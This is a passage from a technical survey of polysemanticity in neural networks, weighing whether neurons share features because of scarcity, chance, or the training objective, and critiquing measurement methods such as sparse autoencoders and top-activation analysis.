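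One of the circuits shows how hard it can be to decide whether a unit is polysemantic. To close a string, the model uses one unit that is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. If the features are "double quote" and "single quote", the units represent their sum and their difference, the same 45-degree rotation that Shi and colleagues use to show that polysemantic neurons do not require superposition. But the model uses the first unit to find the quotation mark and the second to copy its type, so the features are probably better described as "is a quotation mark" and "which type", with one unit for each. Adding neurons would create no pressure to change this representation.

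Some units in the sparse models remained polysemantic by any description, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of units may be fundamentally useful, or that layers with millions of units instead of thousands would remove it. Training may also have failed to use some of the available capacity, since some neurons were inactive. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This again compares different kinds of model, so it does not test whether the sharing in ordinary models was necessary.

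### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models, which split a layer into many small networks, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word), so the model can have many more neurons than it uses at once. An expert that receives only certain kinds of text also has fewer features to represent. If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, they should share less in experts than in an ordinary layer that uses the same number of neurons per token.

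*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this with small autoencoders. It compared an ordinary network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions with models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network stored the most features per dimension, and adding experts lowered that number. The ordinary network also had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This is consistent with the idea that overlap helps when dimensions are scarce, since the ordinary network used it to store more features. It fits less well with the paper's suggestion that mixture-of-experts models could be more interpretable without sacrificing performance.

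Chaudhari and colleagues calculate features per dimension by averaging over experts and then dividing by the number of experts active at once. The average uses normalized routing weights, which already add up to 1. With weights defined this way, the extra division divides the result by 1, 2 and 5 in the three models, so some of the apparent decline comes from the formula. The hidden layers are also linear, so the experiment concerns overlapping directions rather than individual neurons.

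Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested neurons in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or kinds of code, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost enough to detect the concept. Single neurons did much worse in ordinary models, but the gap narrowed as the classifier received more neurons. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that used a smaller share of their experts at once did better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent of its experts at once, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 per cent.

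The number of weights alone does not explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion weights but uses about 1 billion per token, did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses all of its 7 billion. If the two models predicted text equally well, this would suggest that a model of that total size can work with less sharing than OLMo-7B has. But the two models have different architectures, so the comparison would not show that an ordinary layer could do the same.

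The test also favors mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept, but they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 90 per cent of those tokens contained the concept, a classifier that labeled every token as containing it would have an F1 score (a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect) of 0.95 without using the neuron. They also reported the score of the best expert in the best layer for each concept. If a model uses 6 per cent of its experts for each token, an average expert receives about 300 of the 5,000 tokens, and only 75 of those are in the test set. The best of many scores from such small samples will tend to be high by luck.

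Both effects probably become stronger as routing becomes sparser, so they could produce at least part of the trend across models. A fairer comparison would test an ordinary model's neurons on the same selected tokens, with as many chances to find a good neuron. Without that control, the results fit the prediction but can't show how much less features share neurons in experts, or whether a shortage of neurons is the reason for sharing.

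## How polysemanticity is measured and what distorts the measures

Researchers know the features in a toy model, so they can switch on one at a time and compute how much of a neuron's response goes to its strongest feature, as Jermyn and colleagues did. But nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers have to guess them from the text that activates a neuron, from words chosen in advance, or from the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. Wrong guesses can make neurons look more or less polysemantic than they are.

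### Reading the inputs that activate a neuron most

The simplest method is to run many texts or images through a network, collect the ones that activate a neuron most, and look for what they have in common. If they fall into unrelated groups, the neuron counts as polysemantic. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents an automated version that writes several descriptions for each neuron and scores how much they differ. One neuron in GPT-2 XL received descriptions about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles, so it scored as highly polysemantic.

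Groups can also appear by chance, so Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, calibrate their scores for image neurons against a null. They multiply three scores, for how well the groups separate, how well they match labeled categories, and how much their meanings differ. In the image classifier ResNet-50, later layers scored substantially higher than earlier ones. Bağcı and colleagues split units with a clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically and leaves out ambiguous cases, so it also gives a rough count of a unit's meanings. It can only find meanings that occur in the chosen set of images.

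All these methods focus on strong activations, so when a neuron has one main feature, they can miss its weaker responses to other features. The absolute-value networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* have neurons like this.

### Random directions can look meaningful too

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activated single coordinates of the final sentence embedding in BERT, an early Google language model. According to Shi and colleagues, one coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four collections.

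The researchers then repeated the exercise with random directions. Annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sentence sets for coordinates, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction can pick out a different kind of sentence in each.

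The experiment compared only 25 coordinates with 33 random directions, so it could have missed a moderate difference. These coordinates are also not the outputs of a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, so there is less reason to expect them to differ from other directions. The result therefore does not show that random directions are as meaningful as ordinary neurons. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in an image classifier seemed meaningful less often than neurons did. Still, coherent top examples are weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning unless random directions do clearly worse on the same test.

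### Shared words and shared meanings

Another approach starts from known concepts and measures how much their neuron activations overlap. If many neurons respond both to "bank" as a lender and to "bank" as a riverside, they seem to mix two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested whether the shared word could explain the overlap instead. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

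| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

The sentences covered 407 nouns and verbs that human annotators had labeled as having at least two clearly different meanings. The researchers recorded the activations of neurons in the model's feed-forward layers at the target word. They measured overlap mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations are proportional. They also compared which neurons were active, counting a neuron as active if its absolute activation was above the median for that sentence. By that rule, half the neurons are active for every sentence, so even two unrelated sentences would share about a third of the neurons active in either, and overlap is hard to interpret without a comparison condition.

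In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The result also held in the three models tested on Wikipedia sentences.

To compare the two effects, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between these two conditions by the difference between sharing both word and meaning and sharing neither. If a shared word adds $a$ to the overlap and a shared meaning adds $b$, the ratio is

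$$R = \frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

$R$ is 0 when the two effects are equal and 1 when only the word matters. The word's share of the combined effect is $(1+R)/2$. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87 to 65 per cent.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because both meanings of "bank" enter the model as the same input vector. The researchers computed the same ratio from the input vectors alone and got values between 0.71 and 0.89. In six models that read text from left to right, the ratio in the first layer was slightly higher than the input value, and they interpret this as the layer amplifying the word's effect. In BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA, the ratio was already below the input value in the first layer. It also fell below the input value in the later layers of the left-to-right models, as one would expect if a model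 first represents the word itself and gradually represents its meaning.

### Neurons that respond to word forms

Ait Hou and Hwa also classified individual neurons, calling them sense-blind if their average activations for a word's two meanings differed by less than half a standard deviation, and sense-selective if they differed by more than two. Without using the meaning labels, they also identified word-form detectors, which are neurons that responded reliably to one word and less to others. In GPT-2, 67 per cent of these detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. With about ten sentences per meaning, roughly 70 per cent of neurons with no real difference between meanings would pass the test for sense-blindness, so the result is close to what we would expect if word-form detectors carried no information about meaning.

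They then replaced the activations of groups of neurons with averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing neurons selective for the second meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on the others. For the first meaning, the corresponding increase was 0.55. Removing random neurons lowered perplexity by as much as 0.64, so only the effect for the second meaning is clearly larger than the effect of removing random neurons.

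To correct for word forms, the researchers lowered the polysemanticity scores of the 50 neurons that most strongly detected each word's form. In GPT-2, this reclassified 6.5 per cent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. They consider this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only about 1.6 per cent of a layer's neurons for each word. About 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word, but the test sentences were all about words with several meanings, so this figure is not the share of measured polysemanticity that is spurious.

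Whether a neuron for the word "bank" is polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature. If the feature is "the current word is 'bank'", the neuron is monosemantic, and it is probably useful, because a model has to recognize the word before it can work out the meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that such neurons are not evidence of superposition, but do not dispute that they may be useful. The neuron still causes trouble for someone who wants to edit a model's information about lenders, since changing it also affects information about riversides. When the researchers restricted edits to sense-selective neurons, a score for how selectively the edits affected one meaning rose slightly, from 0.519 to 0.540.

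Testing a neuron on synonyms could distinguish one that detects the word form "bank" from one that mixes the word's two meanings. A word-form neuron should not respond to "lender" or "riverside" when "bank" is absent. If a neuron responds to both, it mixes the two meanings, regardless of how it responds to "bank".

### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

A third approach trains a sparse autoencoder and treats each of its units as a feature. The number of active units depends on how many units the researcher provides, and many of them hardly ever fire. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, by Leonard Bereska and colleagues, instead gives each unit a weight $p_i$, its share of the total activation over many inputs, and computes

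$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^H.$$

The entropy $H$ is higher when activation is spread over more units. The effective number of features, $F$, is 4 when four units are equally active, and about 2.6 when one unit has 70 per cent of the activation and the other three have 10 per cent each. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the width of the layer and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition.

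Across 100 toy networks that each stored 20 features in five neurons, the counts from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' own weights. This supports using the method to rank networks, but the correlation would be just as high if every count were twice too large. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the autoencoder grew if the activity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading $F$ as a literal number of features. For one early layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 units were active. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in the text but 10,000 in a figure.

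The ratio is also a poor indicator of whether individual neurons are polysemantic. If an autoencoder correctly recovered all 256 equally frequent features from the collision model with 1,024 neurons, the ratio would be only 1/4, although about 32 features would share a neuron. $F$ can also understate the number of dimensions needed for exact storage. Four features at right angles with unequal activity need four dimensions, even if $F$ is 2.6.

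Autoencoders can also split one feature into many units. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data with two underlying features in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 units had a lower combined error and activity penalty than the best one with two units. The training objective can therefore favor many units even when the data has few features.

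### Autoencoders with nearly untrained directions

People usually check an autoencoder's units by testing whether someone can describe them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much scores on this test depend on learning the right directions. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In one version, they required each unit's output direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

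Each unit's score measured how well a language model could predict which of 100 passages activated it, using a description that another model wrote from the unit's strongest activations. Half of the passages activated the unit, so guessing would score 0.5. The constrained autoencoders scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also performed similarly to the fully trained ones in detecting named concepts with a single unit (0.69 compared with 0.72) and in changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 compared with 0.72).

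These directions were less random than the constraint suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a constrained unit could still point substantially toward a real feature. When the researchers froze the output directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the score for changing facts fell too. Training could still adjust when each unit fired. In the opposite control, fixed random input directions largely determined when units fired, and about 30 per cent of the units still scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

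Other tests separate trained from untrained directions more clearly. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2 must work out which of two people receives an object. Autoencoders with frozen directions were markedly worse than those with trained directions at controlling the answer through a few units. The controls therefore show that some common measures are too easy to score well on, but Korznikov and colleagues say the controls are not a verdict against autoencoders.

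Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, where some features were much more frequent than others. Each design had the correct number of units, 3,200, and explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but all four missed most of the features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

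### Units that mix features

An autoencoder's units can themselves be polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa found that, of the units that were active for a word with several meanings, 18 to 36 per cent per layer did not distinguish between the meanings. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many units gave nearly the same result. But these units are not necessarily polysemantic, since a unit for "singular noun" would respond equally to both meanings of "bank" and still have only one meaning itself.

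In the researchers' own example, one unit responded similarly to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fired on 47.5 per cent of inputs. An automatic label described it as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which is clearly wrong. The researchers conclude that the unit encodes word form, but a unit that fires for so many words cannot identify any one of them. The range of 18 to 36 per cent is therefore better read as the share of units that ignore the difference between meanings than as the share that combine them.

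A different kind of mixing comes from features that occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, by Tommaso Mencattini, Francesco Montagna and Francesco Locatello, works out when this mixing is the better option in a small case with three features and two units. Suppose the features are "is written in French", "mentions Paris" and "mentions a dog". The autoencoder can either use separate units for Paris and dogs and drop French, or use one unit that always reconstructs French and Paris together and another for dogs.

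The first choice makes an error on every French text. The second makes one whenever exactly one of French and Paris is present. Comparing the two, the joint unit has the lower error if

$$P(\text{French and Paris}) > P(\text{Paris without French}),$$

which means that more than half of the texts that mention Paris are in French. Common features can meet this condition without being correlated, and correlated features can fail it. For example, if each feature appears in 1 per cent of texts and 40 per cent of the Paris texts are in French, the correlation is about 0.39 but the condition fails.

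This example has fewer units than features. Real autoencoders have many more units, but they limit or penalize activity, so training can still favor one joint unit over two separate ones. Shi and colleagues point out, however, that the network being studied may itself merge correlated features, in which case a merged unit describes it correctly.

Mencattini and colleagues also looked for a measure that could detect mixing in real autoencoders. Their theory predicts that allowing an autoencoder more active units or larger errors cannot raise the lowest polysemanticity it can achieve. They tested nine common measures against this prediction by comparing pairs of autoencoders trained on Gemma. The automated description score violated the prediction in 89 per cent of pairs, and even the best measure did so in 35 per cent. But the theory concerns the best possible autoencoder under each limit.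 An autoencoder that is both less accurate and less sparse than another may just be a worse one, and it could also be more polysemantic. The test therefore gives reason to distrust the scores but does not prove them wrong.

### How the distortions affect estimates of each cause

An estimate of necessary sharing depends on a count of features, and an estimate of incidental sharing also depends on the total amount of sharing.

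Word-form neurons inflate measures of total polysemanticity. They respond to both meanings of a word because both arrive as the same input, so the overlap requires neither a shortage of neurons nor an unlucky initialization. Researchers will overestimate necessary sharing if they attribute all overlap to a shortage, and incidental sharing if they subtract the necessary amount and attribute the rest to chance. Since the overlap also appears in very large models, it could easily be mistaken for incidental sharing that persists as networks get wider.

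Looking only at the strongest activations, or at one narrow collection of text, hides secondary meanings and makes the measured total of polysemanticity too low. Incidental sharing is then more likely to be underestimated than necessary sharing, because the necessary minimum comes from a separate count of features.

Errors in that count can make incidental polysemanticity look necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a layer with 1,000 neurons represents 950 features, so none of its polysemanticity is necessary. An autoencoder that splits 100 of the features in two would count 1,050, and at least 50 features would seem to lack a neuron of their own. If the layer instead represents 1,050 features and the autoencoder misses the 100 rarest, the count is 950 and the layer appears to have enough neurons. The entropy-based count can also hide a shortage, because it gives rare features little weight.

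An autoencoder that merges features can lower the estimates of both necessary and incidental polysemanticity. If it treats French and Paris as one feature, the layer seems to need fewer neurons than it does. A neuron that responds to both then looks monosemantic, even if another neuron was available to represent one of them.

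## Which cause dominates in language models

According to a September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from each cause. Such a measurement would need a count of the model's features and a way to tell whether a model of the same width could do as well without features sharing neurons. Researchers have neither for any large model. The available evidence is indirect and helps only where the explanations lead to different predictions.

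### The number of features per neuron

Consider a layer with 16,384 neurons, slightly wider than the layers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. If it represents 16,384 features, there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but the collision formula $n^2/4m$ still predicts 4,096 shared neurons, which hold half of the features. If the layer represents ten times as many features as it has neurons, each neuron must hold ten on average, even if every feature uses only one neuron. If every feature uses six neurons, the average is 60.

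A simple model shows how the balance changes between these cases. Suppose that each feature lands on one random neuron and that a neuron can hold any number of features. A neuron then stays idle with a probability of about $e^{-n/m}$. If $n$ exceeds $m$, at least $n - m$ features must join a neuron that already holds another, and each idle neuron means that one more feature does so unnecessarily. For 16,384 neurons, the numbers are:

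| Features per neuron | Features that must join an occupied neuron | Further features that join one by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,745 |
| 1 | 0 | 6,027 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 2,217 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 110 |
| 10 | 147,456 | 1 |

(At one feature per neuron, the collision formula gives 4,096 instead of 6,027 because a neuron in that model can keep at most two features.)

How much features share neurons depends mostly on the ratio of features to neurons. When there are fewer features than neurons, all of the sharing is avoidable. Above about five features per neuron, chance adds almost no further sharing.

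Which features share a neuron can still depend on chance. If each neuron has exactly ten features, 737,280 pairs of features share a neuron. If a second training run grouped the features at random, only about 40 of those pairs would share one again. A shortage of neurons would then explain why each neuron has ten meanings, but the particular combination, such as cats and cars, would be due to chance.

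### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ on four tests that researchers could in principle run on a language model.

| Test | Shortage of neurons | Chance collisions | Sharing favoured by the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again from a new random seed | Same amount of sharing, but partners may change | Similar amount, but almost all partners change | Same amount, with many of the same partners |
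| Widen the layer but keep the same features | Sharing is avoidable once each feature can have a neuron | Number of shared neurons falls as $1/m$ | Sharing can persist at any width |
| Check how often partners occur together | Less often than other pairs | About as often as other pairs | Depends on the penalty, but often more |
| Give each feature its own neuron | Task loss falls | Task loss barely changes | Task loss stays the same or falls, but the penalty rises |

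The seed test is the most sensitive test for pure chance. In the collision model with 16,384 features and 16,384 neurons, two features that share a neuron in one run have a 1 in 32,768 chance of sharing one in the next. Two runs with 4,096 shared pairs each would usually have no pairs in common, so many recurring pairs would rule out pure chance. They would not establish a shortage, because a shortage alone would not favor one partner over another that works equally well. For pairs to recur, something in the data would have to make some partners better than others.

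How often two features occur together can be evidence of why they share a neuron. Features that share a neuron with opposite signs cancel when both are present, so when neurons are scarce, the lowest loss comes from pairing features that seldom occur together, such as cars and dogs in InceptionV1. Incidental polysemanticity starts from random initial weights, which don't depend on co-occurrence, although training may later separate some features that often occur together. Weight decay and activity penalties can instead merge such features.

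The width test is hard to apply because wider models also learn more features, so the ratio of features to neurons may hardly change. Some evidence suggests that individual neurons matter less in larger models. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* in which removing one neuron for French text raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model probably detects French with several neurons, which would be unexpected if extra width simply gave each feature its own neuron.

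Splitting a neuron is also a limited test of why its features share it. Suppose two independent features are each present at strength 1 on one input in 1,000 and share a neuron with opposite signs. Both are present on one input in a million, so giving them separate neurons lowers the average squared error by only 0.000002. That is 0.1 per cent of the error from ignoring both features, and the reduction is the same whether they shared a neuron because neurons were scarce or by chance.

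Stopping two features from sharing a neuron, without widening the network, would distinguish the two causes better. If another neuron is idle, one feature can move there without raising the loss. If every neuron is in use, the network has to drop a feature, which raises the loss by 0.001, 500 times as much as the interference does. A researcher would need to know what the features are to run this test.

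### Vocabularies and the output layer

A common argument that language models have too few dimensions is based on vocabulary size. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) points out that language models must represent between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens in hidden states of a few thousand dimensions. If every token has its own direction, many directions must overlap.

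This argument applies to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, but not to the neurons inside each block. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, more than the largest of these vocabularies. Tokens can also share dimensions easily, because exactly one token occupies each position.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested the argument more quantitatively in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They began with a version of the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* in which some features are more frequent than others. When the network represented only the most frequent features, the loss came from the features it dropped, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common the dropped features were. When it represented all of them with overlapping directions, the loss came mostly from interference. The squared overlaps between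 these directions average about $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" also examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the hidden state. Apart from a constant that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$, while the paper's toy model predicts $m^{-1}$.

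The match in overlaps is weaker evidence than it appears. Random directions in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so an untrained output head would show the same trend. Random placement also gives nearly the same average as the best possible arrangement. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the random average is 0.00100 and the theoretical minimum is 0.00098.

An exponent near 1 could also have other explanations. Liu and colleagues mention one in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent noise, so averaging over more of them reduces the loss as $1/m$. They argue that this explanation applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Larger models in these families are also deeper, and the researchers could not separate the effects of depth and width. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output head, so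 it does not show what happens in the intermediate layers.

In the same toy model, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Strong weight decay made the network represent about as many features as it had dimensions. When they pushed the length of each feature's vector toward 1, the network represented nearly all 1,000 features and reached a lower loss. Networks of the same width had the same shortage of dimensions, so the training settings determined how much sharing that shortage produced.

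Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to reduce superposition in language models too. This is compatible with the calculation in which weight decay pushes correlated features together. Weight decay removes features that are not worth the weight they need, and it favors a common direction for features that predict each other. Liu and colleagues did not study why language models have strong superposition, but they suggest that the cross-entropy loss may contribute.

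### The millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A direct count of a model's features would be better evidence than its vocabulary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the autoencoders' units had a recognizable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the researchers set its activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

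The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million units. Of these, 2, 35 and 65 per cent respectively were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live units. If even a small share of the live units are separate features of the model, those features far outnumber the few thousand dimensions of a typical residual stream.

But the count grows with the size of the autoencoder and had not levelled off at the largest size. Templeton and colleagues found that larger autoencoders had units for rarer concepts, so part of the increase probably reflects real features that the smaller ones missed. Another part may come from splitting one feature into many. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder wider than the layer provides candidate directions but does not show that they are the model's features.

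Outsiders also can't tell from the feature count whether neurons are scarce. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they cannot calculate how many features it has per neuron.

Templeton and colleagues compared the units with individual neurons. For each unit in a random sample from the smallest autoencoder, they looked for the neuron in any earlier layer whose activation correlated most strongly with the unit's. For 82 per cent of the units, the best correlation was 0.3 or less. They also inspected 50 random neurons, which typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the autoencoder's units.

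These correlations are too low for a model in which most features have their own neuron and a few pairs share one by chance. If a neuron responds equally strongly to $r$ independent features of equal frequency, its correlation with each is $1/\sqrt r$. The correlation would be 1 for a feature with its own neuron and about 0.71 for a feature that shares a neuron with one other. A correlation of 0.3 or less requires at least 12 features per neuron, which looks more like a shortage of neurons.

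Correlations this low can have other causes, however. If a monosemantic neuron responds to dogs and the autoencoder has separate, equally common units for 12 breeds, each unit's correlation with the neuron is also about $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. A feature that the model computes with many neurons can also have a low correlation with each of them. The result is therefore evidence against chance pairs being the main departure from one neuron per feature, but it does not show that the model has too few neurons for its features.

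### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds to test whether the same neurons recur. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were "universal", meaning that another copy had a neuron that consistently fired on the same inputs.

The simplest collision model predicts many more neurons with counterparts in another run. With one feature per neuron on average, half of the features have their own neuron in any one run. If two runs are independent, a quarter of the features have their own neuron in both, so about 25 per cent of all neurons would have an exact counterpart. With ten features placed at random on each neuron, almost none would, because two neurons from different runs would rarely share more than one feature, and sharing one would give a correlation of about 0.1.

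The observed 1 to 5 per cent would fit a combination in which a few features have their own neurons and the rest share with partners that change from run to run. The capacity theory of Scherlis and colleagues predicts something similar, in which the most important features get whole dimensions and less important ones share. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that removing universal neurons significantly increased the loss, which is some evidence that these neurons are important.

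The numbers do not establish this account, because neurons in different models could also fail to match if the models learned different features or spread the same feature over several neurons in different ways. A clearer test would identify the features in each model, then check separately whether the number of features per neuron is similar across models and whether the same features share neurons. If only the number is similar, it is probable that a shortage of neurons determines how much sharing occurs and that chance determines which features share a neuron.

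Tracking neurons during training has given mixed results so far. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, universal neurons appear early, and over 80 per cent remain universal at later checkpoints. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behavior settles during training but the neurons responsible for it keep changing. These results can both be true if the stable neurons are a small minority. If neurons can exchange roles while behavior stays the same, many arrangements must work about equally well, which would make any particular arrangement incidental.

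*TopK Language Models* (2025) follows neurons in a 24-layer model with a modified architecture and shows one that gradually becomes specific to a single concept. This does not distinguish the explanations, because neurons lose most of their initial connections in the collision model and would also specialize if training gave important features their own neurons. It would be more useful to know whether the initial weights predict which features a neuron ends up with.

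### Interference that different models share

The strongest evidence against pure chance comes from a comparison of two models. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) analyzed Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 units each. They measured interference between two units by the cosine of the angle between their directions, and similarity in meaning by comparing descriptions of the units written by a language model. They then looked for pairs with unrelated descriptions but strongly overlapping directions in both models.

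Gong and colleagues found 459,229 such pairs. One recurring combination was places with data types in programming languages. When asked whether each pair might have a less obvious connection, two other language models found a plausible one in only 27.7 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that models share an organization that people find hard to understand, and that this challenges theories that polysemanticity is an accident of training.

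The pairs also had some influence on larger models. Gong and colleagues started a prompt with text that activates a unit which interferes with, for example, place names. They checked whether place names entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. The table compares the success rates with those for random text.

| Target | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 20.8% vs 18.2% | 12.7% vs 10.7% | 28.2% vs 24.5% |
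| Numbers | 31.9% vs 30.6% | 29.9% vs 27.2% | 8.9% vs 7.1% |
| Science | 20.1% vs 17.9% | 20.4% vs 20.2% | 48.2% vs 42.2% |

All but one of these differences are statistically significant, though most are small. For numbers, text from units with lower interference worked slightly better in two of the three models. Several other kinds of target showed no clear transfer.

Random initialization does not easily explain the shared pairs, since the two models started from unrelated weights. But their number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some pairs would match by coincidence. A single autoencoder of this size has about 537 million pairs of units, and the researchers analyzed several layers. Shuffling the interference values in one model and recounting the matches would estimate how many to expect by chance.

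Even if most matches are real, they do not point to a shortage of dimensions. Both models learned from large collections of English text, so features that occur in similar contexts could end up with similar directions in each. Gong and colleagues suggest this for one pair, in which "Beethoven" overlaps with expressions of frustration, perhaps because texts about the composer often discuss his deafness. An objective that favors overlap between correlated features could produce this even in a layer with enough dimensions to keep them separate. The descriptions are also short and automatically generated, so some pairs that seem unrelated may be poorly labeled.

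The results are also consistent with chance playing a role. If 459,229 pairs recur and many others do not, the data could determine some pairs and the random seed the rest. Comparing several seeds of the same model would provide an estimate of the share each determines, which comparing two different models cannot do.

Gong and colleagues also counted how many groups of related features each neuron was strongly connected to. Among neurons with any strong connection, more than a third were connected to only one or two groups, while a few "super-neurons" were connected to more than 500. Random placement would not produce such an uneven distribution. With an average of ten features per neuron, only about 0.3 per cent of neurons would have one or two, and practically none would have even 50. Some neurons must therefore have more features for reasons other than chance, possibly because the architecture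 or the optimizer treats them differently.

### Small circuits of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small groups of neurons that perform a task. Such groups would be difficult to find if models stored every feature across thousands of neurons. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model has to prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed all the others at their average activation.

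About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits of sparse autoencoder units were no smaller. Earlier comparisons found neurons much worse, partly because those comparisons used each block's outputs, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together. Circuits made from those outputs needed about 100 times as many parts as circuits made from neurons.

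This comparison helps separate rotation from the other causes. The features for this task line up much better with the neurons, which have a privileged basis, than with the block outputs, which do not. A randomly rotated code would not show such a large difference. Rotation can therefore explain much of the mixing in the residual stream, but probably not most of the polysemanticity of neurons inside the blocks.

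The 200 neurons may still be polysemantic. The test sentences vary in only a few ways, so most of a neuron's other features stay inactive or constant. A neuron with ten meanings, one of which is "plural subject", would behave in this test as if it had only that one. Finding a small circuit for one task therefore does not establish how many other tasks use the same neurons.

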